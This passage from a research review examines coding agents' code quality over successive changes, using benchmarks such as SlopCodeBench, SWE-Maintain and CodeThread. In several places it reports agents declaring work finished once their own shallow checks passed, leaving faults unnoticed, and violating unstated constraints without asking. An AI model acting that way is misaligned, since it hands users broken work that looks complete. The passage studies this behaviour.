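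Erosion is a more trustworthy measure because it relies on cyclomatic complexity, which dates from 1976 and wasn't designed with language models in mind. But the programs being compared may not be comparable. SlopCodeBench's programs are mostly command-line tools and small web services, and handling their many options and commands tends to produce functions with many branches. The 473 projects include scientific libraries and web frameworks, where such code probably makes up a smaller share. Comparing SlopCodeBench's programs only with small command-line tools written by people would show how much of the gap this difference explains.

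### Asking for better code

The standard prompt gave the agents no reason to do more than pass the tests. Orlanski and colleagues tried two other prompts on three models to see whether the agents could write better code when asked. The "anti-slop" prompt told the agent to avoid oversized functions, heavy nesting, needless defensive checks and similar faults. The "plan-first" prompt told it to plan, write a simple solution, check it, and then tidy the code.

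| Model | Prompt | Checkpoints passed in full | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Standard | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| | Anti-slop | 11.2% | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| | Plan-first | 8.2% | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | Standard | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| | Plan-first | 9.7% | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5.5 | Standard | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
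| | Plan-first | 8.2% | 0.29 | 0.25 |

The anti-slop prompt had a large effect, bringing GPT-5.5's erosion below the human average of 0.34 and its verbosity close to the human figure of 0.19. So a good part of the gap between agents and people comes from the agents' instructions, at least for the better models. But the prompt lists many of the faults that the two measures count, so the agent was partly following the scoring rules.

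With either prompt, programs started cleaner but generally got worse at about the same rate as without them. The exception was GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt, whose code improved between the first checkpoint and the last.

The wording of the prompt may explain some of this. After the first checkpoint, the anti-slop prompt also told the agent to "focus only on adding in the new features/changes", which discourages it from reorganising old code, the work that stops this kind of decay. The plan-first prompt did ask for tidying, but as the last step of a request for a new feature. Neither experiment gave the agent a separate session to clean up between requests, so we can't tell from these results how well that would work.

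Better-looking code also came with slightly worse results. The anti-slop prompt cut the share of checkpoints passed in full by an average of 2.4 percentage points and the plan-first prompt by 3.6, and both raised costs by about 12%. GPT-5.5 passed 18 checkpoints in full with the anti-slop prompt, down from 29 with the standard one. Each model ran only once with each prompt, so some of this could be luck, but none of the six runs with a special prompt passed more checkpoints in full than the standard one.

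### Newer models

Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard now has 34 runs, with models as recent as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, but not yet Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. The table compares the best run from the revised paper with some of the newer ones. "New tests" leaves out tests from earlier checkpoints.

| Model (reasoning effort) | Passed in full | Passed all new tests | Passed core tests | Erosion | Verbosity |
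|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (high) | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (extra high) | 14.3% | 32.1% | 70.9% | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| GPT-6 Astra (medium) | 14.8% | 29.1% | 66.3% | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| GPT-6 Astra (extra high) | 16.3% | 31.6% | 69.4% | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (medium) | 14.3% | 29.6% | 74.0% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (extra high) | 12.8% | 27.6% | 71.9% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
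| Claude Fable 5.1 (extra high) | 13.3% | 27.6% | 72.4% | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The best full score has risen from 29 checkpoints to 32. That is a surprisingly small gain, given that GPT-6 Astra can build most of Zero2Repo's libraries from a full description. Keeping a program sound over many changes may be a separate skill that has improved more slowly. Or some of the hidden tests may check things no agent could reasonably guess. Orlanski and colleagues deliberately leave some edge cases for the agent to infer from the request, and an agent that infers something different from the test's author fails the test however good its code is. Such different models all score between 13% and 16%, which fits the second explanation better, but both could be true.

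Erosion hasn't clearly improved either. Fable 5.1 has the lowest erosion of the newer models at 0.47, compared with 0.49 for GPT-5.5 and a human average of 0.34. Extra reasoning seems to help. Opus 5.5's erosion fell from 0.70 at medium effort to 0.50 at extra high, but at extra high it cost about four times as much per checkpoint ($4.17 against $0.99) and passed three fewer checkpoints in full.

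GPT-6 Astra's verbosity score of 0.16 needs checking before anyone relies on it. Verbosity is supposed to include lines that match a wasteful pattern, but the same leaderboard lists the share of those lines as above 75% for every run, so the two figures can't both be right. If the 0.16 is correct, it is lower than the human average, which would be a change from the models of early 2026.

### Successive changes to existing projects

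SlopCodeBench's agents start from nothing, while most professional work is on programs that already exist. Chen and colleagues built 100 tasks from 68 open-source Python projects. In each task, two agents have up to 20 rounds to bring an old version of a project up to a later one, which is on average 233 days and 71 commits (saved changes) newer. An "architect" looks at the failing tests and writes at most five requirements, and a "programmer" works from those requirements rather than directly from the tests.

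Most of the 20 models caused a regression, meaning they broke something that used to work, in more than three quarters of the tasks. Only two, both versions of Claude Opus, avoided regressions in more than half of the tasks. Newer models always beat older ones from the same company, and the models released in 2026 improved by larger margins than earlier ones. The evidence that results get worse over successive rounds is weak. Regressions became more frequent with each round for 12 models and less widespread for 11, and either count could easily be due to chance.

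Chen and colleagues also compared the agents' code with the human original on tasks the agents had solved. Fifteen of the 20 models scored better than the humans on Pylint, which checks conventions such as line length and naming, but all 20 scored worse on the maintainability index, a standard formula that includes cyclomatic complexity. This is useful support for SlopCodeBench's erosion scores because nobody designed the index around agents' habits.

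Both studies used only Python, though. SlopCodeBench's *scb-check*, a free tool that scores any codebase, counts only duplicated lines towards verbosity in other languages. SlopCodeBench's agents also started every checkpoint without the earlier conversation, which SlopCodeBench compares to a developer coming back to a project after time away. The agents could have left notes in the folder, but they weren't prompted to. Many people who use agents continue a session or keep a file of standing instructions, and their agents may make fewer of these mistakes.

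*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), originally called EvoClaw, avoids both limits but measures only correctness. It divides the history of seven open-source projects in Go, Rust, Java, TypeScript and Python into 98 milestones, which are sets of related changes averaging 570 lines. In one setting, the agent attempts each milestone separately, starting from the real project's code at that point. In the other, it works through the milestones in order, building on its own code in a continuing session, and the harness summarises the conversation when it gets too long.

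Scores fell from over 80% on separate milestones to at most 38% on chained ones, which Claude Opus 4.6 reached in the OpenHands harness. On scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%. Orlanski and colleagues describe the 80% and 38% as pass rates, but they are a combined score, and the difference matters. The score is the harmonic mean of two quantities, which sits closer to the lower of them:

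recall = (new tests fixed) / (new tests required)

precision = (new tests fixed + 1) / (new tests fixed + old tests broken + 1)

An average milestone has about 17 new tests and 6,218 old ones. Suppose an agent gets 15 of the 17 new tests to pass and breaks 25 of the old ones. Its recall is 0.88 and its precision is 16/41, or 0.39, so its score is 0.54. It has lost nearly half of its score while breaking only 0.4% of the old tests. A program that scores 38% can therefore still mostly work. The share of milestones where every test passed is much lower. The best was 13.4%, for Gemini 3 Pro, and most of these milestones came early in a project, before the agent had built much on its own code.

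Scores on the separate milestones may also be inflated. The projects are famous, and Deng and colleagues can't rule out that the models saw some of the real changes in training. A model that memorized a change could reproduce it on the real code, but the memory would help less once the model's own version had drifted from the original. The gap between the two settings would then be larger than the effect of chaining alone.

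Carrying the session over helped for a while. In the middle of a run, agents typically needed about 17% fewer turns than on the same milestones done separately, because they already had context on the project. Late in the run they needed more, as they went back to fix earlier errors. Agents kept getting new features to work at a nearly steady rate, but their precision levelled off early because they kept breaking old behaviour and didn't repair it.

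Deng and colleagues traced each broken test through the later milestones in Opus 4.6's runs. Another model reviewed the failures in these chains and attributed about 57% of them to logic errors, where the agent changed the right part of the program but got it wrong. Towards the end of a project, a growing share of failures were inherited from earlier milestones or came from tests that an earlier fault had stopped from running. A score can therefore keep falling even if the new work gets no harder.

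## Is agent-written code harder to build on, or just already broken?

Messy code matters only if it causes problems later. Agents' programs score badly on erosion and verbosity, but erosion barely predicted whether an agent would pass its next checkpoint. Two things could explain why an agent fails to extend its own program. One is code debt, where the program works but its tangled functions or scattered copies make the next change hard to get right. The other is inherited failure, where the program was already doing something wrong and the new code depends on the faulty part.

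The two sales-tax functions from the invoice example are code debt, because both give the right answer until the rate changes. If the refund function had used the wrong rate from the start, any feature built on it would have inherited a failure. Tidier code would reduce code debt, but preventing inherited failures requires catching the fault before the next change begins.

A benchmark that only gives an agent one request after another can't separate these explanations, because the later requests may also be harder. Researchers avoid this problem by giving an agent the same request twice, once on code people wrote and once on code an agent wrote. *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) did this with 304 bug fixes in 54 Python projects. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when the developers had fixed the earlier ones, and 36.5% when the agents had fixed the earlier ones themselves. The true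 gap is probably smaller, because the team kept only sequences in which one model had solved most of the bugs when starting from the developers' code.

The paper's examples include both code that was harder to build on and code that was already broken. One agent rewrote three files it had no need to touch, and the next fix, which involved two of those files, failed all eight of its tests. Another agent edited only the two files named in the bug report, while the developers had changed five, so a later fix failed even though it changed the right file correctly. The overall figures don't show how much of the gap came from each problem.

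### Agent code that had passed its tests

*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compares working human code with working agent code. Its method, CodeThread, starts from 1,377 tasks in four existing benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified. For each task, the researchers removed the bodies of the relevant functions, leaving only names and inputs, and had an agent rewrite them from a detailed description. They kept the agent's version only if it passed every test the original code passed and didn't already solve the benchmark's task. An agent then attempted that task twice, once on the human functions and once on the rewritten ones. Any difference in results therefore can't come from inherited failures that the existing tests would catch.

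Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5 each ran on the four benchmarks, which gives 16 comparisons. Agents did worse on agent code in 12 of them, better in three and equally well in one. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark with larger changes than SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 gained 0.8 points on the same tasks. Some comparisons cover few tasks, and GPT-5's drop of 12.5 points on another benchmark amounts to two tasks out of 16. Pooling all the runs gives a loss of about five points.

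Patel and colleagues then looked at the 454 cases where only one of the two runs succeeded. In 64.3% of them, the run on human code succeeded. None of four standard measures of the inherited code predicted which run would succeed: cyclomatic complexity, a similar measure that penalises nesting, the number of statements, and a count of operators and operands. When the agent's version checked its inputs or handled errors differently from the human one, the odds that only the run on human code would succeed were 1.83 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 2.92).

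In one task, the human-written function rejected a call that supplied two lists, while the agent's version accepted it and returned a result. The existing tests didn't cover this. The next task's tests did, and they failed, although the agent was by then working on a different function. The inherited code was already wrong rather than hard to change, so this case looks more like an inherited failure than code debt.

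Another model read 262 of the failures on agent code and traced 54 of them (20.6%) to a difference of this general kind that remained in the final program. The true share may be larger, because each run happened only once and some failures could be luck. The opposite result, where only the run on agent code succeeded, occurred about 162 times. If luck works equally in both directions, only about 130 of the 292 failures on agent code need another explanation, and the 54 would be about 40% of those.

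CodeThread provides little evidence about the structural decay that SlopCodeBench measures, because people had already chosen the files, the function names and the overall design. The task description also told the agent what each function should do and often how to do it. An agent that fills in an average of three or four functions has little opportunity to write a 240-line `main()`.

### Agent code that had already failed its tests

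In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents build on their own earlier changes, including any mistakes. Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 episodes from 50 Python repositories, each made of three real changes in their original order. An agent attempts the second and third changes twice, once from the code with the developers' earlier changes and once from the code with its own. The request, hidden tests and model are the same both times, and every attempt starts a fresh session. The team first replayed the developers' changes and confirmed that they broke no earlier tests except a few that a later change deliberately made obsolete, so the agent is responsible for any other broken test.

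The experiment covered five coding systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, with two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash, for a total of 1,996 pairs of attempts. Agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own earlier work, and every combination of system and model did worse. On the first change, where both attempts start from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the opposite direction, which gives an idea of how much results vary by chance. The loss grew from 4.0 points on the second change to 7.2 on the third.

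When all the earlier tests also had to pass, the loss was 14.0 points. Pan and colleagues then split the pairs by whether the agent's own starting code already failed an earlier test:

| Agent's own starting code | Pairs | Change in new tasks solved | New task and earlier tests pass, from developers' code | New task and earlier tests pass, from agent's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,996 | −5.6 points | 33.6% | 19.6% |
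| Already failed an earlier test | 1,349 | −7.6 points | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passed all earlier tests | 647 | −1.4 points | 54.3% | 56.6% |

About two thirds of the starting points were already broken, and agents almost never repaired them. The 1.9% is partly a result of the scoring, because an agent that starts from broken code can only succeed by fixing a fault it wasn't told about. The change in new tasks solved is a fairer test of whether the old fault gets in the way. By a rough calculation from the table, broken starting points account for about nine tenths of the new tasks lost.

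One agent had to add a function to the Python library unidiff to read a list of code changes from text. The developers wrapped the text so that the library could read it like a file. The agent split it into lines instead, which dropped the line endings, and the hidden tests failed. The next request was to let another part of the library accept text in the same way. The agent used the developers' method and passed when it started from their code, but when it started from its own, it copied the line-splitting and failed again.

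In 28% of inherited failures, the agent had produced no valid change, so the next task began without the feature. In another 26%, the tests ran into missing names or functions that took different inputs. Some of that code may have worked but used different names from the developers'. But even when the only inherited problem was a wrong result, like the one above, agents solved 4.4 points fewer new tasks.

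Where the starting code passed every earlier test, agents did about as well on their own code as on the developers'. Pan and colleagues also removed 28 pairs in which the earlier work had already solved the next task or they couldn't check whether it had. Agents then scored 2.7 points higher on their own code (confidence interval −0.5 to +6.1), and the researchers conclude that this rules out a disadvantage of more than half a point. That conclusion applies only to the stricter measure, which also counts the earlier tests. On the new task alone, agents scored 1.1 points lower on their own code (−3.8 to +1.6), so agent code could still be slightly harder to build on.

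Code debt did show up in individual cases. One agent had to make a scheduling library work on Python 3. The developers defined a replacement for a missing Python 2 function once for the whole file, while the agent changed only the lines that used the function at the time. Both versions passed their own tests and the next task's tests. Later code relied on the file-wide definition, so eight of the ten tests for an unrelated request failed on the agent's version.

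The two-thirds figure depends heavily on the models. These agents solved only about 43% of the first tasks, so more than half of the second tasks started from broken code. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) tested stronger models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 73 features that real projects had built up in stages. The median stage took 426 lines of code in the original project. Agents got the next stage's new tests to pass 70.2% of the time after a successful stage and 22.6% after a failed one. Harder features explain some of this gap, but it was still wide between agents working on the same stage of the same feature (72.6% against 29.0%).

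Among runs that had passed everything so far, success at later stages stayed between 66.6% and 77.7%, with no downward trend. This is consistent with working agent code staying about as easy to extend. But the runs that got that far disproportionately had easier features and better agents, and the study has no matching runs on the developers' code.

After a failed stage, the agents failed to notice the earlier error 94.9% of the time. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found much the same in *SWE-Residual*, which gave agents a repository in which another agent had wrongly declared the job finished. The new agent got the original request and no hint that anything was wrong. On repository tasks, the median inherited attempt already passed 98.4% of the hidden tests, so there was usually little left to fix. Yet success rates were 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points lower than when agents started from scratch.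 GPT-6 Sol did best, succeeding 33.5% of the time, compared with 65.6% from a clean start. Most failed runs ended with exactly the same tests failing as at the start, and no agent discarded the inherited work and started again.

### Does untidy code cost anything by itself?

Another way to look for code debt is to vary only how tidy the code is, regardless of who wrote it. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) made six pairs of repositories, each pair matching in behavior but differing in tidiness. For three pairs, agents degraded a clean repository by copying logic, merging files and adding dead code. For the other three, agents cleaned up a messy one. The researchers measured cleanliness with SonarQube, a tool that flags suspicious patterns without running the program. Both work at SonarSource, which makes SonarQube.

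Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code attempted 33 tasks ten times on each version of the code, for 660 runs in all. It passed 91.3% of the hidden tests on the cleaner version and 92.1% on the messier one. Scores that high leave little room for cleaner code to help, so harder tasks might have shown a difference.

The messier code did take the agent more work. On the cleaner versions, it read about 7% fewer tokens (the chunks of text that models process and providers charge for) and wrote 8.5% fewer. It also returned 34% less often to files it had already edited. The savings came mainly from tasks that involved several parts of a program, where the agent read 10.7% fewer tokens and returned to edited files about half as often.

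In one case, the messy version of a library for Java's compiled code had two methods of several hundred lines, each handling every kind of instruction. In the clean version, each was a short method that called about ten named helpers. The agent could search for the right helper, and it read 35% fewer tokens. But in another task, the clean version spread the surrounding work over more methods and left the central logic as it was, and the agent read 8% more. Cleaner code saved tokens in only 16 of the 27 tasks designed to expose a difference.

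In the pair of repositories with by far the largest difference in complexity, the messy version had about six times as much complexity per thousand lines as the clean one. The agent read roughly 30% fewer tokens on the clean version, but its pass rate was only 1.3 points higher.

In *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in code review. They had agents review and fix 465 pull requests that agents had written, and compared the tokens used with CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 for how maintainable a file is. Each extra point was associated with 3.5% to 6.1% fewer tokens. The association vanished once they allowed for file size, so the difference may come mostly from shorter files. One of the researchers works at CodeScene, which sells the score.

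### How far the studies agree

CodeThread, SWE-Maintain and the cleanliness study all found that conventional signs of messy code do little to predict whether the next agent will succeed. But SWE-Maintain's test is weak because it includes only 36 cases where the agent failed on its own working code and succeeded on the developers' code.

For agent code that passes its tests, CodeThread found a loss of about five points, while SWE-Maintain found no clear loss. Some of the difference may come from what the tests cover, since the clearest cause of CodeThread's loss was behaviour that the earlier tests had missed. Task size may matter too. CodeThread's overall loss was about three points on SWE-bench Verified, where the second change touched 1.2 files on average, and about six on SWE-Bench Pro, where it touched 5.2. SWE-Maintain's changes are smaller still, with a median of 17 lines in one file.

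SWE-Maintain's repositories are also small, with a median of 1,744 lines. An agent can read a program of that size in full, so it is unlikely to miss a second copy of a tax rate. Code debt should hurt most in programs too large to read in full. The cleanliness study used larger repositories, of roughly 26,000 to 137,000 lines, but its agents made only one change to each copy, so small problems could not build up.

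*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) comes closer to large-scale work, with 5 to 15 successive requests and two to four hours allowed for each. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed every step in 18.5% of its runs. But each step starts only from the agent's own code, so we can't tell from this result whether that code was hard to change or already broken. Answering the question for large programs would require repeating SWE-Maintain's paired design with stronger models and many more steps.

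The three main studies measure only how agent-written code affects later agents, but people make almost nine in ten of the later commits that modify such code, according to *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026). A tangled function that an agent can reread in seconds may take a person an afternoon to understand. Pan and colleagues advise teams to protect later maintenance by keeping the old tests passing rather than by reviewing agent code for style or structure. That may be reasonable for a small program that only agents will maintain, but their data can't support it for code that people also have to change.

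The best evidence on how people build on AI-assisted code predates coding agents. In *Echoes of AI* (2025), a preregistered randomised trial, developers working without AI extended programs that other people had written with or without an AI assistant. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues report that the trial found no significant difference in the CodeHealth of the resulting code. The assistants of that time helped people write programs, so the result may not apply to programs an agent wrote alone.

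## Why does quality fall as size grows?

Agents do worse on larger tasks. A simple explanation is that a larger task gives an agent more chances to make a mistake. Untidy code accounts for little of the decline in the programs that researchers have tested.

### Compounding errors

Suppose a program has n requirements and an agent meets each one with probability p, whatever happens with the others. The chance that it meets all of them is

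p^n

An agent with a p = 0.99 chance of meeting each requirement meets all of ten requirements 90% of the time. With 320 requirements it succeeds only 4% of the time, although it is no worse at any one of them. Raising p to 0.999 increases that 4% to 73%. Many papers explain long-task failures this way. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), for example, attributes them to small error rates per step that compound until an agent that is reliable on short tasks nearly always fails on long ones.

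The size at which the agent's chance of success falls to one half is

n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

If an agent meets each requirement independently with probability p, its chance of meeting all of them falls to 50% at about 69 requirements for p = 0.99 and 693 for p = 0.999. An agent with a tenth of the error rate can therefore handle a task ten times as large with the same chance of success. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this relation to argue that small gains on short tasks can greatly extend the length of task a model can finish.

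Agents also test their work and fix what they find. If checking catches and repairs a share c of the errors, the failure rate for each requirement falls from (1 − p) to (1 − p)(1 − c), and the chance of a fully correct program becomes

[1 − (1 − p)(1 − c)]^n

With p = 0.99, this gives:

| Share of errors caught and repaired | 32 requirements | 320 requirements | 3,200 requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
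| None | 72% | 4% | about 0% |
| 90% | 97% | 73% | 4% |
| 99% | 99.7% | 97% | 73% |

Checking that catches nine in ten errors reduces the errors left in a program as much as using a model that makes a tenth as many. But the checking has to keep improving as the program grows, because making the program ten times larger offsets a tenfold cut in the share of errors that get through.

*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) found that agents often check their work too little. The researchers tested GPT-5.6 Sol on 16 of the hardest ProgramBench tasks, in which the agent rebuilds a program that it can run but whose source code it can't read. In all 17 runs that they read by hand, covering seven of these tasks, the agent stopped right after one of its own checks passed, with many hidden tests still failing. When it rebuilt skeema, a database tool, the agent's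 own tests had never connected to a database.

Adding one sentence to the prompt, telling the agent to try out the original program's whole interface first, raised its average score on the hidden tests by 6.7 percentage points, from 56.4%. The median gain was only 1.3 points, so a few tasks account for most of the improvement. The sentence did little for GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6.1 Sol. GPT-6.1 Sol already worked about twice as long as GPT-5.6 Sol before stopping, and scored 73.5% without the added sentence.

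Checking can also get harder as a program grows, because more features depend on the same code. While rebuilding a compiler, an agent in the same study added an error check that rejected any string followed by a line break. Every import line in the compiler's input language ends that way, so programs with imports stopped working. The agent then ran 27 tests, but they all used one-line programs and missed the fault. Lyu and colleagues traced 15 such breaks in long runs with several agents. In 14 of these cases, the agent had tested its edit, but never with an input that the edit caused the program to reject.

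An agent may also have evidence of an error and not use it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, mostly on research questions rather than code. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on it. These figures can't be used to estimate c, though, because they leave out runs in which an agent caught its mistake and went on to succeed.

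### Whether errors are independent

The formula assumes that each requirement succeeds or fails independently. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption on requests to simulated web services, such as renewing an expired login and then fetching a reading. It had 19 models attempt each job alone and then in chains of up to 20 connected jobs. If failures were independent, the single-job success rates would predict that 41.4% of the 20-job chains succeed. The models completed 74.4% of them, compared with 92.9% of the single jobs, so length lowered success far less than the formula predicts.

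Some of the gap comes from the grading, which checks only a chain's last job and the earlier steps it depends on. The 74.4% also leaves out two of the eleven simulated services, where no model passed most of the long chains. Including them lowers the figure to 60.9%, still well above the prediction for the other nine.

Of the 219 failures on the 20-job chains, 169 came from runs that did all the required work but reported the answer wrongly. Just two services were involved in 167 of those failures.

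When errors cluster like this, a much larger share of programs can be fully correct at the same average error rate. Suppose two agents each get 99% of requirements right on average, in programs with 320 requirements. The first makes its errors at random, so only 4% of its programs are fully correct. The second gets 10% of the requirements wrong in one program out of ten and makes no errors in the others, so 90% of its programs are fully correct.

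Real coding agents look more like the second one. Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, examined 147,002 runs by agents fixing real software issues, with many attempts at the same issue. They computed an intraclass correlation, which is 0 if two attempts at one issue are no more alike than attempts at different issues, and 1 if attempts at the same issue always end the same way. It was between 0.71 and 0.82 in all four combinations of model and harness. Issues that were hard with one harness were mostly hard with another harness running the same model. When attempts at the same issue did end differently, the first 20,000 tokens did not usefully predict which would succeed.

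All the models were open-weight and the tasks were repairs, so the figures may differ for the strongest models or for whole programs. CropChat's results point the same way, since all three runs agreed in 77% of cases. Compounding alone could produce some of this clustering, because an issue with very many requirements would fail nearly every time. But the clustering is hard to explain if failures are mostly random slips, which another attempt would usually avoid.

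*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of work on long tasks, calls independent compounding a useful null model, not a confirmed law. It describes outcomes as bimodal, meaning a run either goes well or goes badly wrong. The formula is therefore better for showing how size and checking trade off than for predicting a success rate. If an agent repeatedly fails the same tasks, something about those tasks must be causing it.

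### Limited context

One possible cause is the limit on how much text a model can attend to. When a conversation nears the limit of the context window, the harness shortens it, a step called compaction. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) lists problems users report after compaction: agents drift from earlier plans, return to approaches the user had rejected, redo finished work, and act on plans the user has not yet approved.

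*TraceLab* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, found compaction in only 9.7% of them (18.4% of Codex sessions and 4.5% of Claude sessions). Sessions with compaction averaged 3.7 rounds of it, and the top 1% had 33 or more. Large tasks probably make up a disproportionate share of these sessions, but the study doesn't break down its figures by task size.

A long conversation may also lower quality before the context window is full. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) calls this "context rot" and cites Hong and colleagues (2025) for the claim that performance falls sharply with length. It also reports that the model Qwen3-Coder-Next averaged 8 million tokens and 154 turns per problem on a set of software repairs. Such totals normally count the conversation again each time the harness resends it, so the average request was probably closer to 50,000 tokens.

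However, agents can do without much of that text. *CliffCompaction* (2026) describes a method that cuts mainly tool calls and their output once the conversation reaches a set length. On coding and terminal tasks, agents using it matched or beat agents that kept the full conversation, at lower cost. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reported in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) that training its model to summarise its own work led to fewer errors than prompting it for a summary.

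Lyu and colleagues tested the effect of a long conversation more directly. They took the code that single agents had produced after 8 to 12 hours on three hard ProgramBench tasks. Some agents resumed the old conversation, while others continued from the same code with an empty conversation, which the researchers cleared again every three hours. The agents that started with an empty conversation were ahead after the first hour in all six comparisons, but finished clearly ahead in only one.

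The task in that case was to rebuild a program for viewing differences between files. The resumed agent spent its first hour on syntax highlighting, the one open item in its notes, and six hours later it still passed the same tests. The fresh sessions read the notes and the manual, tried a wider range of options, and passed 10 to 20 more tests within half an hour. The old conversation seems to have kept the agent's attention on one problem, which is a different fault from forgetting.

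### When dividing the work helps

A main agent can also give parts of a job to subagents, which are separate sessions that each start with an empty conversation and report back. If the context window were the main limit on large tasks, dividing the work this way should help a lot.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, tested three coding agents (GPT-5.4 in Codex, Opus 5 in Claude Code and K3 in Kimi Code) on 354 tasks, with and without subagents. The table shows how subagents changed the average share of hidden tests passed, in percentage points, with benchmarks ordered from the smallest programs to the largest.

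| Benchmark | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (small repairs) | −0.6 | −11.9 | −15.3 | −9.3 |
| RepoZero (translate code to another language) | −0.3 | −23.4 | −1.2 | −8.3 |
| NL2Repo (build a Python library from a description) | +2.6 | +3.8 | −6.6 | about 0 |
| ProgramBench (rebuild a program) | +4.8 | −1.3 | +0.2 | +1.2 |
| LoopsBench (a series of dependent changes) | +6.0 | +2.9 | +4.1 | +4.3 |

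The average gain from using subagents rises with task size, as the context explanation predicts, but only Codex shows a steady increase. The average on RepoZero is negative almost entirely because Claude Code did much worse with subagents there. On ProgramBench, Claude Code and Kimi Code passed under 2% of the tests with or without subagents, in runs that took about 40 minutes, which was the time limit for at least one of the tasks. Each agent ran only once per task and setting, and using subagents took 1.41 to 3.31 times as many tokens overall.

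Lyu and colleagues found similarly small gains from subagents. On 30 randomly chosen ProgramBench tasks, subagents added 1.2, 1.5 and 4.7 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol, at about three times the cost. Two runs of the same setup on the same task differed by about 7 points. With the same budget, a single agent did as well or better.

On the 16 hardest tasks the average gain was larger but shrank with each new model, from 8.8 points to 6.0 to 2.8. The researchers take this as a sign that newer single agents do on their own what subagents used to add. The trend is uncertain, however, because the medians don't follow it. The median gains on those tasks were 4.9, 6.7 and 3.1 points, and on the ten hard tasks in the random sample the median gain rose with each model, from 2.0 to 5.6 to 8.4.

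Using subagents helped when the parts were separate or when a second attempt produced something useful. While Kimi Code's main agent wrote the core of a text-extraction library, eight subagents handled other files and checks, and the job took 468 seconds instead of 734. In a Codex run, the main agent and a subagent each rebuilt the same game program, and the main agent combined the better parts of both. The result passed 292 of 391 tests, while an agent working alone produced a program that didn't build.

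But Li and colleagues found at least one coordination problem in 650 of the 1,062 runs with subagents turned on. A third of the problems involved shared files or settings, often because two agents had written to the same place. In one run, Kimi Code divided 22 commands of a biology tool among 20 subagents and waited for all of them to finish. It allowed them two hours, although the task had a 40-minute limit. Time ran out before all the commands were in place or any final testing was done, and the program passed 92 of 440 tests.

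These failures could hide a real benefit from smaller contexts, so the small gains don't prove that context is unimportant. But restarting a single agent, which avoids the coordination problem, usually made little difference by the end. For programs of up to a few tens of thousands of lines, limited context is probably a contributing cause but not the main one. Neither study shows whether this is also true for a program the size of Paint.NET, which an agent can search but never read whole.

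### Missing specification

The request for a large task also leaves out more detail. In Cursor's benchmark, which is drawn from its engineers' real sessions with agents, the median task changed 181 lines and came with a 390-character request, or about two characters per changed line. SWE-bench Verified and a multilingual version of it had medians of 7 to 10 changed lines and 1,185 to 3,055 characters, or more than 100 characters per line. In one Cursor task, an engineer complained that a job still ended with an error even though its retries had succeeded, and asked the agent to look at the code and logs. The cause was a bug in a separate build tool, which left the first attempt's error in place.

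How much an agent's work suffers depends on which part of its instructions is missing or unclear. *AM-Bench* (2026) removed different parts of the instructions in agent tasks or made them vague. Without a clear goal, the completion rate fell by 57.2 percentage points, sometimes because agents stopped to ask. Without clear constraints, it fell by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that respected the constraints fell by 73 points. When a constraint was missing altogether, every completed run violated it.

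The second kind of omission is more dangerous for someone who doesn't read the code, because the result looks finished. The agent's own tests won't catch it either, since they rest on the same guess as the code. In the compounding formula, an unstated requirement has a low p and a c near zero. Suppose a program has 320 requirements and the agent meets each explicit one with probability 0.999. If all 320 are explicit, the chance of a fully correct program is 73%. If the agent has to guess 20 of them and guesses right 90% of the time, the chance falls to 9%.

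Agents rarely stop when they lack information. For the 18 sets of tasks in *APIFlow-Bench* that no model passed, the graders checked steps the instruction didn't mention. Each set had a reference solution, so the tasks were possible. Agents asked for clarification or reported being stuck only eight times in 1,710 attempts at these tasks. Wan and colleagues leave open whether the missing instructions caused the failures or the tasks were too hard.

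Users often don't know all their requirements at the start, so developers added some later in 87.6% of the sessions behind CropChat and similar tasks. But missing requirements can't fully explain failures on large tasks, because the best agent failed most of its runs even with the full list of requirements that CropChat provides.

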